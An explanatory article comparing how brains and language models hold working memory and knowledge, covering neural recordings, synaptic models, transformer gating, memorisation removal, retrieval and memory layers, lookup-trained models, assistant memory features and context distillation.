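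Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, reached a more conservative conclusion from similar experiments. In one trial, the combined activity of 253 neurons and small groups of neurons was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond intervals. Activity stayed high like this only when the remembered location was one that the recorded patch of cortex responded to strongly. For another location, it was higher in just one interval. They warn that testing an arbitrary location could wrongly suggest that the firing had stopped.

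They also found that neurons that respond to the same location seemed to alternate in firing rather than all fall silent together. Their monkeys had off periods, when neurons distinguished between locations about 78% less strongly than in on periods, but some information remained.

Both studies found that the information in the firing rises and falls, but they reached different conclusions about whether it ever disappears. Neither could record the whole brain. According to *Neural synchrony between prefrontal and visual cortex supports visual working memory* (2026), researchers have found persistent activity in many other areas, so information missing from one patch of prefrontal cortex may still be present elsewhere.

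### How could a synapse hold a memory for a few seconds?

In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that working memory could depend on calcium. When a neuron fires, calcium enters the endings that send signals to other neurons. Some of it lingers, and until it clears, the neuron releases more of its signaling chemical when it fires again. *Alterations of neural activity in the prefrontal cortex* describes the leftover calcium as a buffer that firing can load and refresh.

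Suppose a spike normally releases a share u = 0.2 of the available chemical. In a simplified version of the model, each spike raises this share by

u ← u + 0.2(1 − u)

Five spikes in quick succession take u from 0.2 to about 0.74. Afterwards it falls back towards 0.2:

u(t) = 0.2 + (0.74 − 0.2)e^(−t/1.5)

where t is the time in seconds. After one second without any firing, u is still about 0.48, so a new spike has more than twice its usual effect. After five seconds it is down to 0.22, and the memory has almost gone. (The full model also allows the supply of the chemical to run low.)

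The memory is held by the neurons whose synapses are currently stronger. A weak signal sent to all the neurons could make only those neurons fire together, which would bring back the memory and replenish the calcium.

A newer model by Mongillo and Tsodyks adds a slower change at the synapses, called augmentation, which could record the order and timing of items. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* (2026) notes that the model is conceptual and not based on specific recordings. The model makes the testable prediction that blocking augmentation should damage memory for the order of items more than memory for the items themselves.

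### Bringing back silent memories

In some experiments, memories seem to disappear from people's brain activity and then return. Beukers, Buschman and colleagues describe several of these experiments in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?* In a typical one, a person sees two items and then a cue indicating which will be tested first. While the person waits for the test, researchers can detect the cued item in the person's brain activity, but not the other one. If a second cue then indicates the other item, that item becomes detectable again.

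Researchers can also bring back a silent memory without asking the person to recall it. In one experiment, a magnetic pulse to the scalp produced activity specific to the silent item. In another, the brain's response to an irrelevant image flashed on a screen depended on what the person was remembering.

Beukers and colleagues accept that these experiments are strong evidence for memory traces stored in synapses, but they see no need for a separate, short-lived kind of trace. Episodic memory already stores single experiences by changing synapses, mainly in the hippocampus, and those memories stay inactive until something cues them. The magnetic pulse and the flashed image might have worked by triggering ordinary recall.

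One difficulty is that these experiments reuse the same few items. If the traces lasted, someone who saw a red square in forty trials would have forty similar memories of it and might confuse the current trial with an earlier one. Beukers and colleagues suggest that the brain stores each item with its context, including which trial it belongs to, so the current context retrieves the right memory.

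They propose disrupting the hippocampus to see whether silent memories disappear. But if the memories survived, that wouldn't refute their theory, because they define episodic memory by how long the trace lasts, wherever it is in the brain. Testing whether the trace lasts long after the trial might be more decisive.

### Is the hippocampus needed over a few seconds?

The hippocampus may contribute to memory even over very short delays. Beukers and colleagues cite studies in which patients with damage to the hippocampus or the tissue around it had trouble remembering visual material after four seconds, and in one case after one second. The material was hard to put into words, so the patients couldn't keep it in mind by repeating it to themselves.

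Norris cites a review which found that such patients do worse on short-term tasks only when there is more to remember than short-term memory can hold. Healthy people also rely partly on long-term memory in that situation, so patients who lack it would be expected to do badly.

Both sides could be right about the tasks they have in mind. A test with a four-second delay may not measure only working memory, because the brain can begin forming a lasting memory immediately. The best evidence against a separate store would be patients with hippocampal damage who can't remember one or two simple items for a few seconds. H.M.'s case is evidence for a separate store, at least for material he could repeat to himself.

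### Working memory that lasts for hours

Someone reading a novel keeps track of far more than four items, often for hours. In 1995, K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled readers and other experts store this material in long-term memory and keep only the cues for retrieving it in short-term memory. They called this long-term working memory. It would explain why a reader can answer the phone and then resume the story without restarting the chapter.

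The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski uses the same term for a different mechanism. In The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*, he writes that when two connected neurons repeatedly fire within 10 milliseconds of each other, the synapse between them changes strength. In slices of cortex, 50 or more repetitions produce a lasting change, while fewer produce one that fades over minutes or hours. Sejnowski suggests that this process mainly supports temporary memory, although neuroscientists usually regard it as a basis for long-term memory.

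Sejnowski also suggests that the two kinds of memory use different synapses. Most synapses in the cortex are small and change easily, and these would hold temporary memories, while a smaller number of large, stable ones would hold lasting knowledge. Waves of activity travelling across the cortex would provide the precisely timed firing that the changes require. He compares this to the way a transformer keeps earlier words available while it processes later ones. This is still a proposal, and no experiment has shown that people's memory for the last hour depends on such changes.

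### Do brains keep the two in different carriers?

These theories have different implications for whether working memory and knowledge share the same physical storage:

| Account | What holds the temporary information | Does it also hold lasting memories? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | The activity of neurons | No, though the neurons' synapses do |
| Leftover calcium | Short-lived changes at synapses | Yes, the same synapses can |
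| Episodic memory | Lasting changes at synapses, mainly in the hippocampus | Yes |
| Sejnowski's proposal | Small, easily changed synapses | Mostly not, but larger synapses nearby do |
| Standard transformer | The key-value cache | No, the weights do |

Only the first account describes a division in the brain as clear as a transformer's. In the others, the brain remembers the last few seconds or hours partly by changing its synapses, which are its closest equivalent to weights. A standard language model keeps its weights fixed while it reads, although models with fast weights work more like the brain.

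The brain may well separate stored knowledge from working memory less than language models do, so it is a poor example to hold up against them if the complaint is that they fail to keep the two in different places.

The cache is more like a silent memory than sustained firing in that its entries do nothing until a query reads them. Unlike a silent memory, though, the cache doesn't fade after a few seconds.

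### Gates in the prefrontal cortex and in a transformer

Working memory also needs a way to select what to keep and what to use. One common theory is that groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex act as separate addresses, and the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help control access to them. An input gate determines whether new information enters an address, and an output gate determines which address affects the next response.

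*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer would learn something similar without having it built in. The task, adapted from a test designed for people, uses two registers that each hold one symbol. At each step, the model receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, such as "store, register 1, symbol 5", and has to answer whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. A "store" instruction then replaces the old symbol with the new one, while "ignore" leaves the register unchanged.

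Their transformer had two layers, with two attention heads in each and no feed-forward parts. After training on 100,000 sequences, it got every answer right on new ones. Its second layer gave 86.8% of its attention to steps marked "store" and 0.4% to steps marked "ignore".

To find out what controlled this, the researchers replaced only the keys for a stored step, using the keys the model would have computed if the instruction had been "ignore". The model's attention moved away from that step every time, so the keys worked as an input gate. Changing the register in the query instead made the model look up the other register's symbol, so the query worked as an output gate.

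Not every model learned gating. The researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting points, and five got perfect scores. Three of those five quickly learned to pass both tests for gating. The other 15 answered between 94% and 99.99% of questions correctly, but many of them failed the gating tests, so they probably used some other method. Good performance on a working memory task therefore doesn't show that a model does the task the way people are thought to.

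The gates are also alike only in what they achieve. In the theory of the brain, a closed input gate keeps information out of working memory. The transformer still stores an ignored symbol in its cache, but with a key that later queries don't match.

### Why working memory can weaken slower learning

People seem to learn in two ways, either by working out a simple rule from a few examples or by gradually picking up a pattern that is hard to put into words. The best order for the examples also differs. When people have to sort short lines into one group and long lines into another, they do better with blocked practice, where they see all of one group and then all of the other. When the groups depend on a combination of length and angle, people do better if the examples are interleaved. Psychologists have often explained such differences by proposing two separate learning systems.

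Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced both effects in a single transformer. They began with an untrained model that could learn only by changing its weights. It did better with interleaved examples on both versions of the task. When the examples came in blocks, it forgot much of what it had learned about the first group, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

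Next, they trained a transformer on 12,000 sorting tasks, each with its own simple rule and with examples presented in blocks. The transformer could then learn new tasks of this kind from the examples in its context, without any change to its weights. It did better when the new examples also came in blocks, and it struggled when there was no simple rule.

Finally, they let this network learn both from its context and by changing its weights. Larger errors cause larger changes to the weights, so how the network learned depended on how many mistakes it made. With a simple rule and blocked examples, it worked out the answers from its context, made few errors and hardly changed its weights. Without a simple rule, it made many errors and had to learn mostly through its weights, so it did better with interleaved examples.

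The same thing happened in a second task, in which an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. People saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. For example, they might have to place a blue alligator after seeing only other blue animals and alligators of other colours. In the original study, 47 of 58 people managed this after blocked practice, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, their network did better with interleaved examples. They predict that people would too, but the original study didn't test this.

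However, the network did better with blocked practice because the researchers had trained it using only blocked examples and simple rules. They confirmed that this choice determined whether the advantage appeared. The network therefore shows that both effects can occur in one system, but it doesn't explain why people benefit from blocked practice. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better with blocked examples on the grid task, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. Russin and colleagues speculate that this is because writers tend to group related examples.

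The mechanism also implies that learning something easily from the context should make it harder to remember later. The researchers tested this by randomly blocking the network's attention to some of the examples. The network learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it later remembered more of the examples when they were no longer in its context.

There is some evidence of the same trade-off in people. Russin and colleagues cite experiments in which people with only a few things to keep in mind learned quickly, and their brains showed weaker signals of surprise at the outcomes. When they had more to keep in mind, they learned more slowly but remembered better later. Michael Frank, one of the researchers, says in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while getting things right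 from context doesn't engage long-term memory in the same way.

These results weaken the argument that two ways of learning require two separate systems, since one network can do both. But the network still stores what it learns in either its activations or its weights, and it behaves differently depending on where the learning happens. A deployed language model's weights are frozen, so it can learn only in its activations, and difficulty with a task doesn't improve its memory later.

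## Can knowledge be kept apart from the rest of the network?

A transformer stores its current input separately from what it learned in training, but its weights hold facts and skills together. Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core" would keep the ability to reason but look up most facts.

Karpathy's reason is that stored knowledge makes models fall back on familiar patterns, which leaves them weak at work unlike anything on the internet. He told Patel that people are bad at memorising, and that this helps them because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice. Karpathy also blames the training data. He thinks models have needed so many weights mainly to compress the internet, much of which is junk. He predicts that in 20 years a core of about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation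 and know when it needed to look something up.

### Does reasoning need facts?

People often have to know something before they can think of looking it up. A doctor who has never heard that grapefruit juice interferes with some heart drugs has no reason to ask whether a patient drinks it. Karpathy accepts part of this point: he would keep a basic curriculum in the core and remove only esoteric knowledge, because a model that looked everything up couldn't reason internally. So the disagreement is partly about how much knowledge to remove.

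Liang and colleagues' account of training suggests another objection, which is that a model may need facts to learn to reason, even if it could do without them later.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to reason from fewer facts than usual. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact recurrent model trained on only 40 billion distinct tokens, whereas large models commonly train on trillions. Only a fraction of the training material came from sources meant to teach knowledge, yet the model did well on school and competition mathematics. It also did reasonably well on a test of general knowledge, so it had not learned to reason without also learning facts. The paper proposes pairing a reasoning model like this with a separate store of facts, but doesn't report building the combination.

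### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They deleted the parts of a model's weights that seemed to be used for memorisation, then measured which abilities got worse.

To find those parts, they estimated how sharply the model's error would rise if they changed many weights at once in fixed proportions. Each set of proportions is called a direction. Suppose a change in one direction raises the error by 50 on a single memorised passage and has no effect on 999 others. The average rise is 0.05. A change in a direction that the model uses for ordinary grammar might raise the error by 1 on every passage, for an average rise of 1. The directions with the smallest average rise across many texts should therefore include those that the model uses only for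 particular passages.

The researchers split each weight matrix into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is a pattern in the layer's input, and each uᵢ is a pattern in the error signals at its output. The matrix contains a component for each pair of patterns, and Cᵢⱼ is the amount of that component. Multiplying the typical strengths of the two patterns gives an estimate of how much the component matters across the sample of text. The researchers kept the components with the highest estimates, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this only in the feed-forward parts of three late layers of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

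| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the relevant article in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

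The model lost nearly all of its ability to recite and much of its factual recall and arithmetic, but little of its logical reasoning. Two of the 27 parts of the mixed reasoning test, multi-step arithmetic and counting objects, account for about three-fifths of the drop. Scores on the other 25 fell by only about one point on average.

In one maths problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as before the edit, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

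The gain in logic is less impressive than it looks. In the example Merullo and colleagues give, the edited model grouped the expression incorrectly and got one half of it wrong, but the two mistakes cancelled out and the final answer was right.

These results partly support Karpathy. Much of what helps a model recall facts does little for its logic, so recall and logic must be at least partly separate within the weights. But the edited model still answered most of the trivia questions, and it had all its knowledge while it was learning to reason. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would reason with hardly any facts, or whether it could have learned to reason without them. The researchers also warn that deleted memories may return after further training.

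### Retrieving text

Developers can give a trained model an outside source of facts instead of taking facts out of it. RETRO, which Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, searched a store of trillions of tokens for passages similar to the text it was processing. It read them through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the model's text and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues credit RETRO with loosening the link between a model's size and the amount of knowledge it can use.

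The usual method today, retrieval-augmented generation, is simpler. A separate program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the context, where the model processes them like any other text. According to a survey by Han and colleagues, the original version compared vectors representing the question and each passage, while later systems often add keyword search.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic form of this by adding four Wikipedia passages to each question given to a 360-million-parameter model. The model's trivia score rose from 18.6% to 42.5%.

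An operator can replace or delete a document at any time without retraining. But an ordinary model also stores facts in its weights, and deleting a document doesn't remove those. If a company deletes a former customer's address from its files, a model that saw the address in training might still reveal it.

Retrieval also makes the context longer, which takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that mistakes in splitting or matching documents carry over into the answers, as do conflicts between sources. But retrieval suits questions that combine several facts, if the search finds them all, because models are generally better at combining facts in their context than facts they learned separately in training.

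### Memory layers inside the network

A memory layer is a large table of keys and values within the network, learned during training. It resembles an ordinary feed-forward layer, except that each token uses only a few entries, so the table can grow without much extra computation. Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues developed large versions in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024).

According to Feldman and colleagues, memory layers can improve a model's predictions and factual accuracy, but nobody can directly read or edit their contents. To replace a fact, someone has to retrain the layer or use an editing method. A memory layer keeps its entries in a separate place, but this does little to make a particular fact easier to delete.

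*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) reports that small models with trainable memory banks matched ordinary transformers with twice as many parameters. It leaves improving the small model's reasoning to future work.

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a different approach, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram was meant to save the network from repeatedly working out familiar phrases. When an ordinary model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first two layers may treat "Wales" as the name of a country. A few layers later it has recognised a royal title, and it identifies Diana only at about the sixth layer.

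Engram instead uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries in a large table. A fixed calculation, called a hash, turns the tokens into row numbers, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows. The rows together form a vector e, from which the model computes a key k and a value v. It then compares the key with h, its current activations, to decide how much of the value to use:

α = σ(h·k / √d)

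output = αv

Here d is the length of the vectors, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model also rescales h and k before comparing them. In a text about chocolate bars, for example, an entry for "Milky Way" that mostly reflects astronomy may match the context poorly. The model can then set α close to zero, so that the entry adds almost nothing.

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same text. Each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them for each token. Both were mixtures of experts, which divide their feed-forward layers into many small networks and use a few at a time. One had 55 selectable experts in each layer instead of the other's 72, which left room for an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters.

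The model with Engram outperformed the one without it, by more on reasoning than on factual recall. It scored 55.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 50.9% for the model without Engram. On the factual recall tests, it scored 50.7% compared with 48.8% on TriviaQA, and 19.4% compared with 19.2% on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the lookups saving the model work. Activations at the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the model without it, which suggests that the Engram model had more layers left for reasoning.

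This is some of the best evidence for the complaint that models waste capacity on storing knowledge. It doesn't confirm Karpathy's suspicion that knowledge itself gets in the way, since the Engram model stored slightly more knowledge than the other one. Smaller models did best when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that were inactive for any given token, and giving it much more made them worse.

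With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on a test of reading comprehension. This sharp difference may overstate how many of the facts were in the table, because the rest of the network was never trained to work without it.

Engram slows a model only slightly. Since the tokens alone determine which rows the model uses, the computer can fetch them early from cheaper memory. With a table of 100 billion parameters, the models Cheng and colleagues tested produced text at most 2.8% more slowly.

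Deleting a fact would be harder. One can calculate which rows a phrase uses, but each row contains learned numbers, and unrelated phrases can share it. Clearing the rows for "Princess of Wales" might damage information stored for other phrases and leave some facts about Diana elsewhere in the network.

### Models trained to look facts up

Limited memory language models are designed to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced them as "large memory language models" in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Their example is a sentence that gives Napoleon's date and place of birth and his mother's name. The model should learn that people have mothers and are born somewhere, since this helps with many other sentences, but the name, date and place belong in a database.

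A language model first marked such facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which gave 54.6 million database entries. Each entry links a subject and a relation, such as Napoleon and birthplace, to a value, in this case Ajaccio. The researchers then inserted the lookups into the text and trained new models on it with one change to the usual objective:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), leaving out every t in M

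M contains the positions of the looked-up values. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting "Ajaccio", so it does little to make the model memorise the name, but it does teach the model to look up Napoleon's birthplace and use the answer.

When a 382-million-parameter model with a database wrote short biographies, 31.9% of its factual statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. With the database switched off, the first model's figure fell to 12.8%.

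The database made deletion easy. In one test, the models learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 5% of the authors. Zhao and colleagues removed those authors' entries from the database. Afterwards, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers about them from the answers of a model that had never learned about them, and its other abilities were unaffected. A leading method that deletes facts by changing the weights made the model worse at other things.

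This first version had to write out each query, which took extra tokens, and could handle only facts that fitted the subject-and-relation format. Feldman and colleagues removed both limits in Co-LMLM. To look up a fact, their model produces a special marker, and its activations at that point serve as the query. The database returns a short text, which goes into the context. Each lookup takes one extra step, plus the processing of the retrieved text.

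They compared the new model with an ordinary one trained on the same 90 billion tokens. Both had 360 million parameters:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, with Wikipedia passages | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM, lookups off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
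| Co-LMLM, with Wikipedia passages | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions with short answers, this tiny model did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model that was answering from memory. On obscure subjects, looking up single facts worked better than adding whole passages, but it worked worse on trivia and on T-REx, where the model completes a factual statement. The passages came from a basic keyword search, so a better search engine might change the comparison.

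The model could have scored 33.3% on T-REx without lookups even if fewer than a third of the facts remained in its weights, because some answers are easy to guess, such as the profession of an Indian man born in 1968 (actor). But some facts probably did get into the weights. Feldman and colleagues checked a sample of the training data and found mistakes in the marking, including questions that gave away facts the model was supposed to look up.

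On tests of common sense and easy science, the lookup model averaged 55.1% and the ordinary one 55.0%, so leaving the facts out did no measurable harm to these abilities. But models this small can do little difficult reasoning, so we can infer little from these scores about whether a large model trained the same way would match an ordinary one at mathematics or programming.

Lookups can also fail. Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong fact. Sometimes the model didn't look up a fact when it needed one, and forcing it to do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

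A bigger database may make wrong matches more likely. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which describes a model that retrieves one fact for each question, lists this as a limitation. But expanding Co-LMLM's database from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion only slightly worsened its predictions on simple Wikipedia articles, and clearly improved them on general web text.

Questions that combine several facts remain a weak point, and Zhao and colleagues consider them outside the scope of their method. To find out where Russ's spouse was born, a lookup model would have to retrieve the spouse's name and then look up that person's birthplace. This takes longer than answering from the weights, but it puts the intermediate answer in the context, where people can check it.

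*KARLA* (2026), which adapts a model to a database the user already has, cites theoretical work suggesting that looking facts up is better than memorising them when a model's storage capacity is limited.

### Where does a fact end and a skill begin?

Rare and arbitrary facts, such as the year a student hacking contest began, seem fairly easy to separate from skills, at least in small models. Common facts are harder to remove. Merullo and colleagues' edit reduced the model's accuracy at naming companies' chief executives by 78% but hardly changed its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities. A country's largest city comes up in many kinds of text, so the model may also use the weights that supply it for other tasks.

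Arithmetic can rely on remembered facts or on skill. A person can remember that 7 × 8 is 56 or work it out by adding up eight sevens. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the components they deleted held memorised sums or were part of a precise method of calculation that few other tasks use. In either case, a cognitive core could use a calculator, but it would still need enough sense of number to detect that 220 sheep is too few.

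Grammar is harder than facts to store outside the network. The past tense of "go" is "went", which is as arbitrary as the name of a capital city, but a model uses it too often for a slow lookup each time. Engram can store this kind of information because its lookups are automatic and take almost no time. Its table responds strongly to "by the way" as well as to "Alexander the Great", so it holds common phrases as well as names. Whether something can be stored separately may therefore depend more on how often and how quickly a model has to use it than on whether we would call it a fact.

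Even methods of reasoning can be stored outside the network. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that retrieves written procedures for solving problems. Retrieval improved a model's results in competition mathematics and programming, even though the model had probably already trained on similar material. But in programming, letting the model reason for longer worked about as well, perhaps because it had already learned many of the procedures in training.

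## How can what a model reads become lasting knowledge?

When a conversation ends, an ordinary language model keeps nothing from it. Suppose a user mentions that her son is allergic to peanuts. The model can use this fact next month only if someone saves it as text and puts it back into the context, or changes the weights to store it. Today's assistants save text. Researchers have tried many ways of changing the weights. Some add facts, while others only help the model use knowledge already in the weights.

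### How assistants remember their users

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the model wrote them only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT might still recommend Singapore restaurants after the user had flown home.

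In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. The June 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. The score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

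ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant details when they are likely to help, rather than searching everything for every answer.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, starts each session with an empty context. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then loads the user's written instructions and notes that Claude has made from the user's corrections. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a way to clean up such notes. Claude reads the existing notes and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it has found. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The original notes are kept, so the developer can compare the two sets and discard the new one if they prefer the original.

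A Google user's emails and photos are often many times larger than the model's context window. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes "context packing", which selects and combines the relevant pieces before the model answers.

All these systems change what the model reads and leave its weights alone. (Google Research's sleep framework also has a stage called dreaming, but that one does change weights.)

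A conversation can still change a model's weights, though more slowly, if the company later trains on it. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user has left a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google trains on Gemini's responses after filtering out sensitive data. But this training changes a model that everyone uses, and nobody can rely on it to store a fact such as one family's peanut allergy.

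### Why is it hard to fine-tune in new facts?

The obvious way to put new information into a model's weights is to train the model further on it. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the questions it could already answer correctly. The model learned new answers much more slowly than ones it could already give. As it learned the new ones, it became more likely to make up answers to other questions. Perhaps training a model to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support teaches it to do the same with other questions.

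Training on a text can also leave a model knowing hardly any more about it. Behrouz and colleagues trained models on passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, then asked the questions without showing the passages:

| Method | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
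| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning on a passage gained only 1.5 percentage points, and with 200 passages the gain almost disappeared.

SEAL did much better by having the model rewrite the text first. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model read a passage, write its own training material from it, and then train on that material. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, three years late, the model might write that the bridge was due to open in 1929. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that leads to better answers afterwards, so it gradually learns to write more useful material. Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result when they added reversals and other consequences to their training data.

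These gains are large compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning, but small compared with what the passages contain. The untrained model missed 68.1% of the questions, and the best method reduced that share by only about a quarter.

Fine-tuning can also damage what the model knew before. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses memory layers. Their method finds the table entries that a new fact activates strongly but ordinary training text rarely activates, and changes only those. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on a test of general questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they changed all the weights to teach it the same facts, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only small added matrices.

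This works for the same reason that Ada's new house number didn't change Ben's: their keys had nothing in common. But it needs a model with memory layers, which most models don't have.

### Distilling a text into the weights

A model usually answers well when the relevant text is in its context. Context distillation trains the model to give the same answers without that text.

In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and two Chinese universities developed a version of this. For example, the text might be the manual for a new programming library.

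1. With the manual in its context, the model writes questions that someone might later ask about the library.
2. It answers them, still with the manual in its context.
3. A copy of the model gets the same questions and answers without the manual. Training adjusts the copy until its predictions match the original's.

The copy is called the student and the original the teacher. In simplified form, training minimises

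L = β·KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + α·‖h_teacher − h_student‖²

Here p is the set of probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second part compares their activations, h, after each layer. The constants α and β set how much each part counts. Matching the teacher's probabilities works better than copying its text. In one test with programming libraries, matching probabilities recovered 16.6 percentage points more of the manuals' benefit.

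Training changes only a small number of new weights in the feed-forward layers. Dherin and colleagues give this choice some support by proving that a context acts like a small change to those layers, although their proof covers only one token at a time.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of the text's benefit survives when the text is gone:

recovery = (score after training − score before) / (score with the text − score before)

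If a model gets 10% right at first, 90% with the text and 81% after training without it, recovery is 71/80, or about 89%.

They came close to that when they added 50 facts, one after another, to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Recovery at the end was 88.9%, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on tests of other knowledge and skills. ROME, the single-fact editing method, reached 28.5%. After 50 edits with ROME or three similar methods, between 86% and 91% of the model's answers got stuck in repetition or ran past the length limit.

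The model answered 95.3% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 49.4% of questions that required an inference from them.

The model also needed extra training to keep earlier facts. Each new fact got its own added weights, which then stayed frozen, but all the added weights contribute to the same calculation, so later ones can change the result. The researchers therefore mixed questions about earlier facts into each round of training. With this replay, accuracy on earlier facts was still above 96% after 25 more updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in the better version of the method and 8.0% in the other.

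McClelland's network needed the same kind of mixing when it learned about penguins. For the language model, the researchers kept only the old questions. Before each update, the model answered them again, and the researchers used those answers as training targets, so they didn't have to store the old documents.

Distillation can also pass on skills. Zhang and colleagues tested this with manuals for 15 Python packages released in late 2025 or early 2026. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model on all 15 manuals together, recovery was between 66% and 74%.

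In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the same model did better after training than the original did with a page of advice in its prompt, with recovery of 128% to 133%. After training, it kept only about 88% of its other abilities. The comparison also favours training, because the researchers trained the model on records of successful games but gave the original only a summary.

The texts in these experiments would all fit easily into a context window, since the 50 facts came to about 800 tokens and the 15 manuals to about 5,000. The results therefore don't show whether distillation works as well for a whole library of documents.

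Some methods avoid training on each text. In Doc-to-LoRA, a separate network reads a document and produces the weight changes directly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with one Qwen model, it recovered 95% of the benefit for single facts but only 24% when given 50 facts at once. On the programming manuals, two methods that update a model as text arrives left other abilities almost unchanged but recovered at most 11% of the benefit, so a method can avoid forgetting simply because it learns very little.

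*Cartridges*, a 2025 method, keeps the distilled text outside the weights. It trains a compact key-value cache on practice conversations about a document, and a service can load this cache instead of having the model read the text itself. Unloading the cache removes that information from the model's context. But the cache helps only in conversations that load it, so, as with notes, something still has to decide when it is relevant.

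### The sleep framework

Google Research wrote in October 2026 that a sleep phase could let models keep taking in new facts. In the underlying research, Behrouz and colleagues start from a network whose blocks change at different rates. For example, one block might change ten times for every change in the next. Each change can erase something, so the model first tries to pass on what the faster block holds:

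1. It calculates the faster block's next weights but doesn't use them yet.
2. It activates a few new weights in the slower block. It trains only these, until the model with the faster block's next weights behaves as the model did before.
3. It switches to the faster block's next weights and clears out the extra weights that this block had gained in earlier rounds.

The model generates the training text itself. This is distillation again, with the model's earlier state as the teacher.

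In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice material about something it has read. Each layer that is divided into experts also uses one extra expert chosen at random, which is meant to connect unrelated knowledge. The model then trains a separate copy of itself on each promising piece of material and gets a reward if the copy improves.

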